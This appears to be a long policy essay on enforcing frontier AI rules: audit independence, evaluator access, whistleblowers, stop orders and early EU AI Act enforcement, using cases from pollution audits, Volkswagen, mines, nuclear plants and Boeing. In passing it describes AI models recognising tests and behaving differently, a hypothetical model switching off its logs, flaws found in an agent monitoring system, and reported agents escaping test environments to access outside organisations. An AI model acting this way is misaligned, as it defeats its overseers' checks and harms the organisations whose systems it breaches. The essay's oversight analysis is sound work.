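An auditor may find a violation and not report it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to hire and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested this arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. When independent engineers repeated the measurements, they found that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit.

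For two years, the researchers changed the audit rules for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had engineers re-measure some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard.

The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The pollution limits had not changed, so the most likely reason is that plants expected the regulator to see true readings. The researchers made several changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

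Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, so they will choose and pay their own auditors, as Gujarati plants did before the experiment. A regulator could instead choose the auditor, pay the fee from a levy on all developers, and have a second team repeat some of the tests. New York already charges developers for its oversight office and could extend that charge to cover audits. Assigning auditors at random would help less than it did in Gujarat, because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model.

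One of them is METR, a nonprofit that says it is funded by donations. It accepts none from AI companies or their employees, according to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its autumn 2026 study of Anthropic but used free tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of a model.

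METR is therefore much less dependent on developers than the auditors in Gujarat were on plants. But it can examine a company's internal data only with the company's permission, and METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. A legal right of access would remove this pressure, as central payment did for the auditors in Gujarat.

How useful an evaluation is also depends on the testers' access. Mehta suggests counting the hours that testers spend on a model and weighting each hour between 0 and 1 according to their access and independence. The illustrative access weights, which nobody has calibrated, are 1 for testers who can examine the model's internal workings and 0.2 for those who can only send it questions. If the testers were equally independent, 1,000 hours of questions would count for less than 300 hours with full access, but a regulator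 that compared only hours would conclude the opposite.

### Products that behave differently under test

Even an honest auditor with good access can get a false result if a product is built to detect the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and ran the pollution controls properly only during those tests. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of two Volkswagens on the road. One emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory.

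The results came out in May 2014, and for more than a year Volkswagen told regulators that technical faults explained them. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. The EPA's formal accusation covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen said that about 11 million worldwide had the software.

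Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise emissions tests, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. The developer can then be as mistaken about its product as the regulator is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. The threat of a fine gives a developer a reason to look for the problem, but it does not make the test more accurate.

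The road measurements suggest a better check: comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. Suppose the model that switches off its logs does so in one of every 10,000 ordinary sessions but in none of 10,000 test sessions. Even if it behaved the same way in both, there would be about a 37 per cent chance that the tests would miss the behaviour, so officials could conclude little. With 50,000 test sessions, that chance would fall below 1 per cent, so if the behaviour still never appeared, officials would have good reason to think the tests were misleading.

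This comparison requires records of real sessions, with protection for users' privacy. It is also less useful for the worst dangers, because a car emits a little excess pollution on every journey, while the first clear sign that a model can help make a weapon might be an attack. Developers still need to test for such abilities before release, and to treat a reassuring result as weaker evidence if the model may have recognised the test.

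### What METR could establish about Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are among the few public cases of an outsider comparing a frontier developer's claims with its internal evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR (2026) agreed, partly because of its own tests, but judged the report's evidence inadequate. The report relied on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. A regulator that checked only whether the conclusion was right would have missed these faults, which could matter more with a stronger model.

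In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

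The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for faster AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in use in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

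An official would probably struggle to punish Anthropic for the August statement, because it matched the company's central estimate and the laws in California and New York excuse reasonable statements made in good faith. The public version was not clearly false, but it was less informative than the private one, and only someone who had read both could know that.

For its own estimate, METR's staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Benchmark scores gave a figure of 1.9 times, which fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny. Because the range is so wide, METR's criticism of the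 August report is more about how Anthropic presented its evidence than about whether its estimate was wrong.

Readers cannot check most of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and improving its models, before METR had reached any conclusion. Brinsa notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

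Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid speeding up other developers. That is a reasonable concern about publishing research methods, which could intensify the race that safety rules are meant to restrain, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the evidence from officials with a duty of secrecy. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should see the full assessment and endorses a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A regulator with the evidence could also ask another team to repeat METR's analysis, which would test METR's judgment as well as the company's.

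Outsiders may find a fault and still be unable to confirm that the company has fixed it. In a three-week exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. OpenAI says it has repaired those that affected its production systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. A regulator should therefore plan for a second visit whenever an evaluation finds a serious weakness.

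### Evaluators who work inside the company

Outside evaluators learn more if they can stay at the company. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. In October 2026, Anthropic announced better terms, giving six METR employees workspace, equipment and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic gave up its veto but can still require redactions in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them.

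An evaluator who sits near the engineers might hear about the disabled logs months before any report was due. But people who work beside a company's staff every day may come to see its problems as the staff do. They may also avoid conflict with the staff because it would make their own work unpleasant.

Evidence from factories supports this worry. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed almost 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers to large brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had audited the factory before and when the supplier paid for the audit. Conditions may have improved between visits, though the researchers tried to account for differences between factories. The effect of payment also matches the result of the experiment in Gujarat.

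Anthropic compares its arrangement to resident bank examiners, whose record is mixed. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked finance professor David Beim to investigate its supervision of banks. His 2009 report described excessive deference to the banks, and one person he interviewed thought that examiners began to side with a bank within weeks of arriving. These interviews show that insiders saw a problem, but not how often it changed a decision.

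Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company. Conflicts of interest over possible jobs are harder to rule out because the field is so small. During the autumn assessment, one member of METR's team was discussing a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

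A regulator could reduce the danger by moving evaluators between companies every year or two and barring them from joining a developer soon after examining it. A drawback of rotation is that each new evaluator needs time to understand the company's systems. Occasional visits by a team that knows nobody at the company would help show whether the resident evaluators had become too lenient. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, stresses that results are hard to compare when evaluators use inconsistent methods. The two teams would therefore need to agree on some common tests.

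METR has also acknowledged that its practices in 2025 would not have held up against a developer that tried to game a review. Access works best with a company that wants outsiders to find its mistakes. If a company does not want this, the regulator needs information from people the company did not select.

### Whistleblowers

Employees often have that information. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17 per cent of them, compared with 10 per cent for auditors and 7 per cent for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market.

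In 82 per cent of cases where the employee who revealed the fraud was named, that employee reported being fired, resigning under pressure or losing responsibilities. Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to come forward. In health care, where an employee can receive a share of what the government recovers, employees revealed 41 per cent of frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, and the study covers only frauds that came to light, but the gap is large.

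When several employees know about a violation, a small increase in each one's willingness to report it can make the regulator much more likely to find out. Suppose ten employees know that a developer skipped a test, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of telling the regulator. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If better protection raises each person's chance to 10 per cent, the chance that at least one reports rises to about 65 per cent.

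If officials can prove and defend half of the cases they hear about, the chance of punishment rises from about 20 to 33 per cent, which is high enough for the EU's maximum fine to deter the month-early release in the earlier example. The true gain could be smaller because employees do not decide independently, and each may wait for someone else to speak.

The European Commission launched a reporting tool for the AI Office in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can use it to report suspected violations anonymously, and officials can send them questions through an encrypted inbox. Since 2 August 2026, EU whistleblower law has also protected people who report violations of the AI Act from retaliation. The law probably offers little protection to an engineer who works in San Francisco and is fired there.

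California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. Other staff must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. An engineer outside the protected group who notices a danger but doesn't know whether it breaks any rule therefore has weaker protection.

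Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 offers whistleblowers a reward. The SEC pays them 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. The same percentages of California's maximum fine would be $100,000 to $300,000, which may be less than the value of the stock a researcher would put at risk by speaking out. For a $1.5 billion EU fine, the reward would be $150 million to $450 million, far more than anyone would need. A fixed reward, or compensation for lost pay and stock, would work better than a percentage for whistleblowers at AI companies.

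A whistleblower can report only what someone inside the company knows. If nobody tested a model for a dangerous ability, employees can't reveal that the model has it, but they can report that nobody ran the test. Officials can act on that report without knowing what the test would have found.

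## Licence withdrawal and other orders that stop a developer's work

If an employee reports that a developer has not run a required safety test, officials may want to keep the model off the market until it does. They need the power to issue a stop order, meaning any order that halts an activity, such as one that suspends a training run or revokes a licence. A stop order can prevent a harm that a fine would only punish afterwards. It can also cost a company much more than a fine, so the threat of one may settle a dispute.

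### Why a drastic threat can be a weak one

John Braithwaite counted Australia's oil and gas regulators among the "benign big guns", agencies with severe powers that they hardly ever used. These regulators could stop production on a rig at "stupendous cost". He recognised that companies discount such a threat when the regulator has no milder penalty, because the public and politicians will not accept so drastic a response to an ordinary violation.

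The developer in the earlier examples has $50 billion in annual revenue and gains $420 million by skipping tests. Losing its licence for a year could cost it $50 billion. If it puts the chance of that at 1 in 200, its expected loss is $250 million, less than it gains by skipping the tests. A two-week suspension of a model that brings in half its revenue would cost about $960 million. If the developer puts the chance of that at 1 in 2, its expected loss is $480 million, which is more than it gains.

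Officials could bluff, though Braithwaite left open how far bluffing can give regulators "an image of invincibility". A bluff would probably not last long with frontier developers, because there are so few that all of them would notice the first time officials backed down.

Braithwaite gave up the "benign big gun" as a general theory in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (2014). The theory implies that a more severe threat in the background makes milder measures work better. He cited research by Erica Chenoweth and her colleagues, who found that nonviolent resistance to a regime is twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle, but that peaceful movements did worse when a violent group fought alongside them. This suggests that a threat can backfire if onlookers think it is illegitimate, though it does not refute the theory for business regulation, since closing a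 factory is not violence.

### Coal mines that inspectors could close

Federal inspectors in the United States can order miners out of the dangerous part of a mine if, for example, they find an imminent danger or the operator has not corrected a violation in time. The operator loses production until it fixes the fault and the miners can return.

By the government's count, inspectors issued 48 of these withdrawal orders in 2009 at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia. On 5 April 2010, an explosion there killed 29 miners. The orders had made the company correct particular faults but had not changed how it ran the mine.

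Congress had created a stronger power in 1977 for mines with a "pattern of violations". Once a mine receives a pattern notice, inspectors must order miners out of the affected area each time they find another serious violation, until an inspection of the whole mine finds none. The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010) found that the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) had issued only one such notice in 32 years. MSHA issued it in 2008 but did not enforce it because a review commission had changed some of the underlying citations.

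MSHA took almost 13 years to write the rules for using the power, and it added two restrictions that the law did not require. It would warn a mine before issuing a notice, and it would count only final violations, which gave operators a reason to contest each one. From 2007 to 2009, its computer program identified 89 mines with a possible pattern of violations. Officials dropped 21, ten of them because managers had limited how many mines each office could take on. They warned the other 68, and district managers recommended a notice for nine. In six of those nine cases, the agency's lawyers or the review commission had changed the violations the recommendation relied on.

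Operators could also gain time by submitting a plan for improvement. MSHA inspected a mine within 60 days of a warning, but if there was a plan, it allowed 90 days from the plan's date. One plan was a single page of brief points, and nobody checked whether operators carried their plans out. ProPublica reported that operators also frequently challenged the violations themselves. To avoid a notice, a mine had to reduce its rate of serious violations by 30 per cent or to the national average. A mine with three times the average rate could therefore avoid a notice while its rate was still more than twice the average.

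Managers recommended a notice for only nine of the 68 mines they warned, but there is good reason not to credit the warnings with all of the improvement. The agency had selected these mines because their recent records were unusually bad, and some would probably have improved anyway. Of the ten mines that received no warning because of the limits on numbers, eight later reduced their rates too, though this group is small and any reduction counted as an improvement.

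A programming error left Upper Big Branch off the list of mines warned in 2009. A warning alone might not have prevented the explosion. An inspector collected dust samples there on 15 March 2010 to check whether the operator had spread enough crushed rock to stop coal dust from exploding, but the laboratory didn't finish testing them until 7 April, two days after the explosion. According to MSHA (2012), the operator also hid violations by giving its foremen advance notice of inspections so that they could correct the violations first.

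After the disaster, MSHA began to use the power, issuing pattern notices to two mines in April 2011. Safety+Health's *MSHA puts two former Massey mines on potential POV notice* reports that MSHA warned two more that August, both formerly Massey's, after audits found that they had misreported or failed to report 24 injuries. In 2013 MSHA abolished the warning stage and stopped requiring violations to be final. The law had allowed the severe sanction of a pattern notice all along, but until 2011 mine operators had little reason to believe they would face one.

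### A nuclear plant that stayed closed for two years

Nuclear regulators had a more credible threat, but they nearly waited too long to use it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio delay a shutdown meant to check for cracked tubing. When the plant closed in February 2002, inspectors found that leaking boric acid had almost eaten through the six-inch-thick steel cap on the reactor vessel, as the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, described this as the industry's most serious safety issue since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

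The NRC kept the plant closed with a letter. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the letter confirmed commitments that FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, had made, including finding the cause of the damage and getting approval before restarting. FirstEnergy agreed to keep the plant closed, presumably because it knew the NRC could order it to, which is how a benign big gun is supposed to work.

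FirstEnergy expected the repairs to delay the restart by 60 to 90 days and cost $5 million to $10 million. It expected replacement power to add $10 million to $15 million a month, for a total of at most about $55 million. Instead, the plant stayed closed for two years, and repairs and replacement power cost about $600 million. The NRC also fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, the agency's largest fine ever, and the company paid $28 million in a settlement with the Department of Justice. The shutdown therefore cost about eighteen times as much as the fine and settlement combined.

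FirstEnergy replaced the damaged part and had to change how the plant's managers treated safety. During the shutdown, regulators also found design flaws in the cooling pumps, which the company replaced. The NRC's *EA-03-214* (2004), a letter dated 8 March, allowed the plant to restart but ordered an independent inspection every year for five years.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on its software. The agency had estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, after most other countries had done so.

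The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted 20 months and cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. Boeing redesigned the software, and pilots had to train in simulators before flying the aircraft again. The FAA also took over the final certification of each new MAX, which Boeing had previously handled, and began returning that work only in 2025.

In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing. The long, expensive grounding earlier had corrected a design fault but had not ensured that Boeing built every aircraft properly. The FAA then limited production to 38 MAX aircraft a month, which Reuters' *Boeing wins FAA approval to hike 737 MAX production* (2025) calls unprecedented. Shepardson and Catchpole explain that planemakers receive most of an aircraft's price on delivery, so limiting production also limits their income.

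The limit stayed at 38 jets a month for 21 months. Yamat and Funk (2025) report that the FAA raised it to 42 in October 2025, after its inspectors had reviewed Boeing's production lines. The effect of the limit itself is hard to judge. According to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*, investigations and a strike kept Boeing's production far below 38 a month in 2024, and Boeing reached the limit only in the second quarter of 2025.

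A limit of this kind may still be easier to use than a grounding, because the company keeps operating and officials can relax the limit in steps. An AI regulator could similarly restrict a model to a few vetted customers until the developer completed a test.

Something had already gone badly wrong with the mines, the reactor and the aircraft, and none of these cases includes a comparison with a similar company that received no order. They are therefore better evidence of how officials use such powers than of how much the powers improve safety.

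### What officials could stop at an AI developer

Most jurisdictions do not license AI developers, so they have no licence to revoke. New York's registration rule is the closest to a licensing requirement. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market, and some bills in the US Congress would require approval before release. Elsewhere, a regulator would need a power to stop a particular activity.

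| Order | If officials later lift it | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend training | The developer resumes from a saved copy, having lost time and perhaps paid for idle computers | Dangerous abilities that the partly trained model already has |
| Halt internal use | Staff can start using the model again at once | Changes the model has already made to the company's software |
| Delay release | The developer releases the model later and loses some sales | Risks from using the model inside the company |
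| Withdraw a model on the market | The developer restores access, but some customers may have left | Harm already done, and copies that customers run themselves |
| Stop distributing published weights | The developer can publish them again | Copies that other people have already downloaded |

Delaying a release is usually the easiest of these orders to justify, because nobody outside the company depends on the model yet. But a delay would not help with the model that switches off its logs while staff use it to write software. Officials would have to halt that internal use, and would need the company's records to check that it had stopped.

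Withdrawing a model becomes harder once customers have their own copies. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model it has supplied to the US military. If a regulator ordered only Anthropic to withdraw such a model, the military's copy would keep running, so the regulator's orders would have to cover customers too.

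Even that would fail once a developer had published a model's weights, because officials could not find everyone who had a copy. They would have to stop a dangerous model before the developer published the weights.

### Licences tied to computing power

If a government required a licence for large training runs, it could stop a developer's runs by revoking the licence. The 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation* discusses licensing as one option for the most capable models. In a simple version, a law would forbid training above a certain number of operations without a licence, and cloud companies would check for one before renting out enough computers for such a run. The law would be harder to enforce against a developer that owned its data centres.

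*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building licence checks into AI hardware. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. Before a very large training run, this processor would check for a valid digital licence, which an authority might grant after an audit, and block the run if it found none.

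The chip's licence would expire after a set period, and the authority could revoke it by refusing to renew it. Petrie and colleagues argue that this is the only reliable way to build a remote off switch, because the chip's owner controls what reaches the chip and could block an order to stop. An owner who blocked all messages would also block renewals, so the licence would expire. But if a licence lasted three months, a developer could keep using the chip for up to three months after officials decided to stop it.

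The same chips could encrypt a model's weights so that only approved chips could run them. This would allow a model to be withdrawn after customers had received it, provided that no unencrypted copy had left the system. Encryption would not help with models whose weights are already public.

The scheme would give enormous power to whoever issued the licences. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring several governments to sign each licence, and letting chips without one continue a basic set of safe work. They also acknowledge that early versions might be less secure, and that a developer could divide a large system into smaller models that each appeared to comply. Chips already in use without the second processor would not be covered. For now, a regulator would have to rely on ordinary legal orders and cloud companies' records.

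### What weakens the threat

A government is less likely to stop a model it needs. Hospitals, banks and ministries that have built their work around a model could not all replace it quickly, and a developer could remind officials of that whenever they threatened to withdraw the model. A regulator could prepare by asking important customers to keep a second supplier ready. Acting before release would also help, because nobody would depend on the model yet.

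Rivals also gain when a regulator stops one company. In 2019, the year of the grounding, Airbus delivered 863 aircraft and Boeing 380. But airlines faced a queue of several years at Airbus, so many waited for the MAX. A business can often switch to another AI model within days, so a suspended developer could lose more of its customers. This makes the threat of suspension more powerful, but it also makes officials more reluctant to carry it out, especially if the customers were likely to go to a less careful company or a foreign one. Requiring the same test of every model with similar abilities would reduce this problem within one country, but not between countries.

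A developer might also threaten to move abroad. It could escape an order against training by using data centres in another country, although moving computers and researchers takes time. An order that bars a model from a market is harder to escape, because it applies wherever the company trained the model. The developer could avoid it only by giving up its customers in that market, so the threat of such an order works best when the market is as large as the EU's.

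### The Pentagon's action against Anthropic

A power to exclude a company can be used for purposes other than safety. In 2025, the US Department of Defense (now calling itself the Department of War) was using Anthropic's model Claude and had signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions, but still refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

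On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide its models without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Declaring it a risk would treat the company as a danger to national security, while invoking the Act would treat it as essential. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic says the supply chain risk designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

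The courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The law Hegseth used required him to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but the court found no record of which measures officials had considered. The officials had also denied the company a hearing before acting.

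In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation, and rejected the claim of retaliation. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

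If the district court is right, officials used a security power to punish a critic. If the appeals court is right, the government may lawfully exclude a developer from military contracts because it keeps safety limits that the government dislikes. Either way, developers have reason to worry about how a future government would use a general power to stop their work, since it could even use that power to make a company less careful.

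The dispute also shows that a government's threat against a developer is weaker when the government depends on its products. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports that the government allowed six months to phase out Anthropic's products and that the military was using Claude in the conflict with Iran. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, a senior Pentagon official told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Officials later discussed using the company's newer model, Mythos.

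The action won Anthropic unexpected allies. Former judges, retired senior military officers, and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting the company. This fits Braithwaite's later concern that an illegitimate threat can strengthen its target. A safety regulator that seemed to be retaliating against a developer for political reasons could lose the support of AI researchers, whose reports it needs.

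### Short suspensions with stated conditions

Keeping a stop order narrow and short can make it credible and harder to misuse. For example, an official could hold back one model for two weeks because the developer had not tested whether it could help with biological weapons. The order would name the missing test, and the developer could release the model as soon as an independent evaluator confirmed an acceptable result.

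Officials could use such an order more readily than they could revoke a licence, because a mistake would cost the developer less. In the earlier example, a month's delay costs the developer $420 million, so a two-week delay would cost about $200 million. Revoking the licence for a year could cost 250 times as much. An official who is only fairly sure that a test is missing could therefore reasonably order the two-week delay.

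Naming the danger in an order also makes misuse easier to detect, because a judge can check whether a test is missing much more easily than whether a company deserves the government's trust. If officials must renew the order with fresh evidence or let it expire, they cannot leave it in place simply because they dislike the company. But these limits work only if a court can review the order within days. In April, the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while it considered the case, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

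The main argument against short suspensions is that two weeks may be too little time. FirstEnergy expected a delay of two or three months at Davis-Besse, but the plant needed two years, and regulators found the faulty pumps only because they kept looking. If an order expires automatically, a developer can also delay giving evaluators access until it expires. The time limit should therefore pause while the company withholds access, and officials should be able to extend the order if a test fails or reveals another danger.

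A company might also treat short suspensions as a routine part of doing business. The Upper Big Branch mine kept operating through dozens of withdrawal orders, each of which ended when the operator fixed the immediate fault. A regulator could prevent this by lengthening each further suspension for the same kind of violation, and by requiring the company to correct the violation's cause as well as run the missing test.

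Badly chosen conditions for lifting an order could also bring back paper compliance. Mine operators gained time by submitting plans that nobody checked, and could escape a pattern notice while their mines were still much worse than average. A developer should have to show that the danger is below a stated level, not that it has written a plan or done somewhat better than before. Nobody yet knows how to measure some dangers. In those cases, officials would have to choose between extending the order indefinitely and letting the company release a model that might be unsafe.

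These objections are reasons to design the orders carefully, but they do not make revocation a better first choice. A short suspension is easiest to justify before a release, when it disrupts no customers and the developer still has the only copies of the model. It is harder to justify once hospitals or the military use the model, and officials may then need to restrict the dangerous functions first and give customers time to switch. If a developer keeps releasing untested models after several suspensions, a regulator would need the power to stop it for longer, and could cite the developer's record of broken conditions to justify using that power.

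## How AI enforcement has worked so far in the EU and the United States

By early December 2026, the European Commission had only asked frontier developers questions, though it can also test their models, fine them and take models off the EU market. In the United States, California had sued OpenAI, and a federal order had led Anthropic to switch off two models for almost three weeks. That order was based on export controls, because the country has no federal law on the safety of frontier models.

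### The order of steps under the AI Act

Four articles of the AI Act set out the Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models, and the AI Office exercises those powers. Under Article 91, it can demand the documents a provider must keep and any other information needed to check compliance. Under Article 92, officials or independent experts can evaluate a model, and the provider must give them access, including to source code on request. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to meet its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine providers.

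Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes these powers as designed to escalate in sequence. But the Act makes only some steps depend on earlier ones:

- To evaluate a model for compliance, the AI Office must first have requested information under Article 91 and found it insufficient.
- To investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model without requesting information first, for example after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise it.
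- To make a provider reduce a systemic risk, the Commission needs an evaluation that gave serious grounds for concern.
- To impose a fine, it must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply.

Article 93 sets no such condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. It requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. In principle, the Commission could therefore restrict a dangerous model before finishing its evaluation, but it would have to justify such a drastic step in court.

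The AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider at each stage. If the provider promises during the dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can end an investigation by offering to change their conduct. A binding promise is a useful step between a conversation and a fine because officials can check the company's conduct against specific commitments rather than a vague standard.

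Article 101 also allows fines for failing to answer requests, giving misleading answers or refusing access, with the same 3 per cent ceiling as for other violations. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million, but those figures come from Article 99, which covers false information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI systems.

### The first formal questions

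The AI Office started with persuasion. Providers' duties applied from August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. According to the European Commission, the AI Office spent that year receiving information from providers and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with them. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the office's approach during that year as "very cooperative".

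The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and it almost certainly first used them on 24 August, the date given in Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. Mills gives the date as 1 September, which probably comes from later and wider press coverage, such as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), published that day.

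The number of companies is less certain, because the Commission sent questions on two subjects. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed to Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about security, but did not name them. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. Some later reports use 30 for both subjects, so they may overstate how many companies had to answer questions about safety.

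The security questions covered how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. These are sensible questions because the answers should describe what a company does as well as what its policy promises. But officials would still need records or tests to verify them.

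The documents were titled "Simple request for information". A first request works much like a warning letter. According to Euractiv, if a company does not reply, the Commission can send a further request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

Virkkunen said the Commission had not sent the security questions to every provider because it was already in close contact with some of them. This is consistent with responsive regulation. Christoph notes that, under its guidelines, the Commission will also place more trust in companies that sign the Code of Practice and send more requests for information to those that do not.

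Under this approach, officials may be slow to make formal demands of the companies they know best. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that the Commission said in September that it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, without disclosing whether either had received a formal request. Both companies had reported serious incidents by then.

### The agents that breached outside organisations

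In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. In September, Google reported a similar incident involving three companies (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters, "It is high time for these providers to get their house in order." He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen writes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a possible recall over specific incidents.

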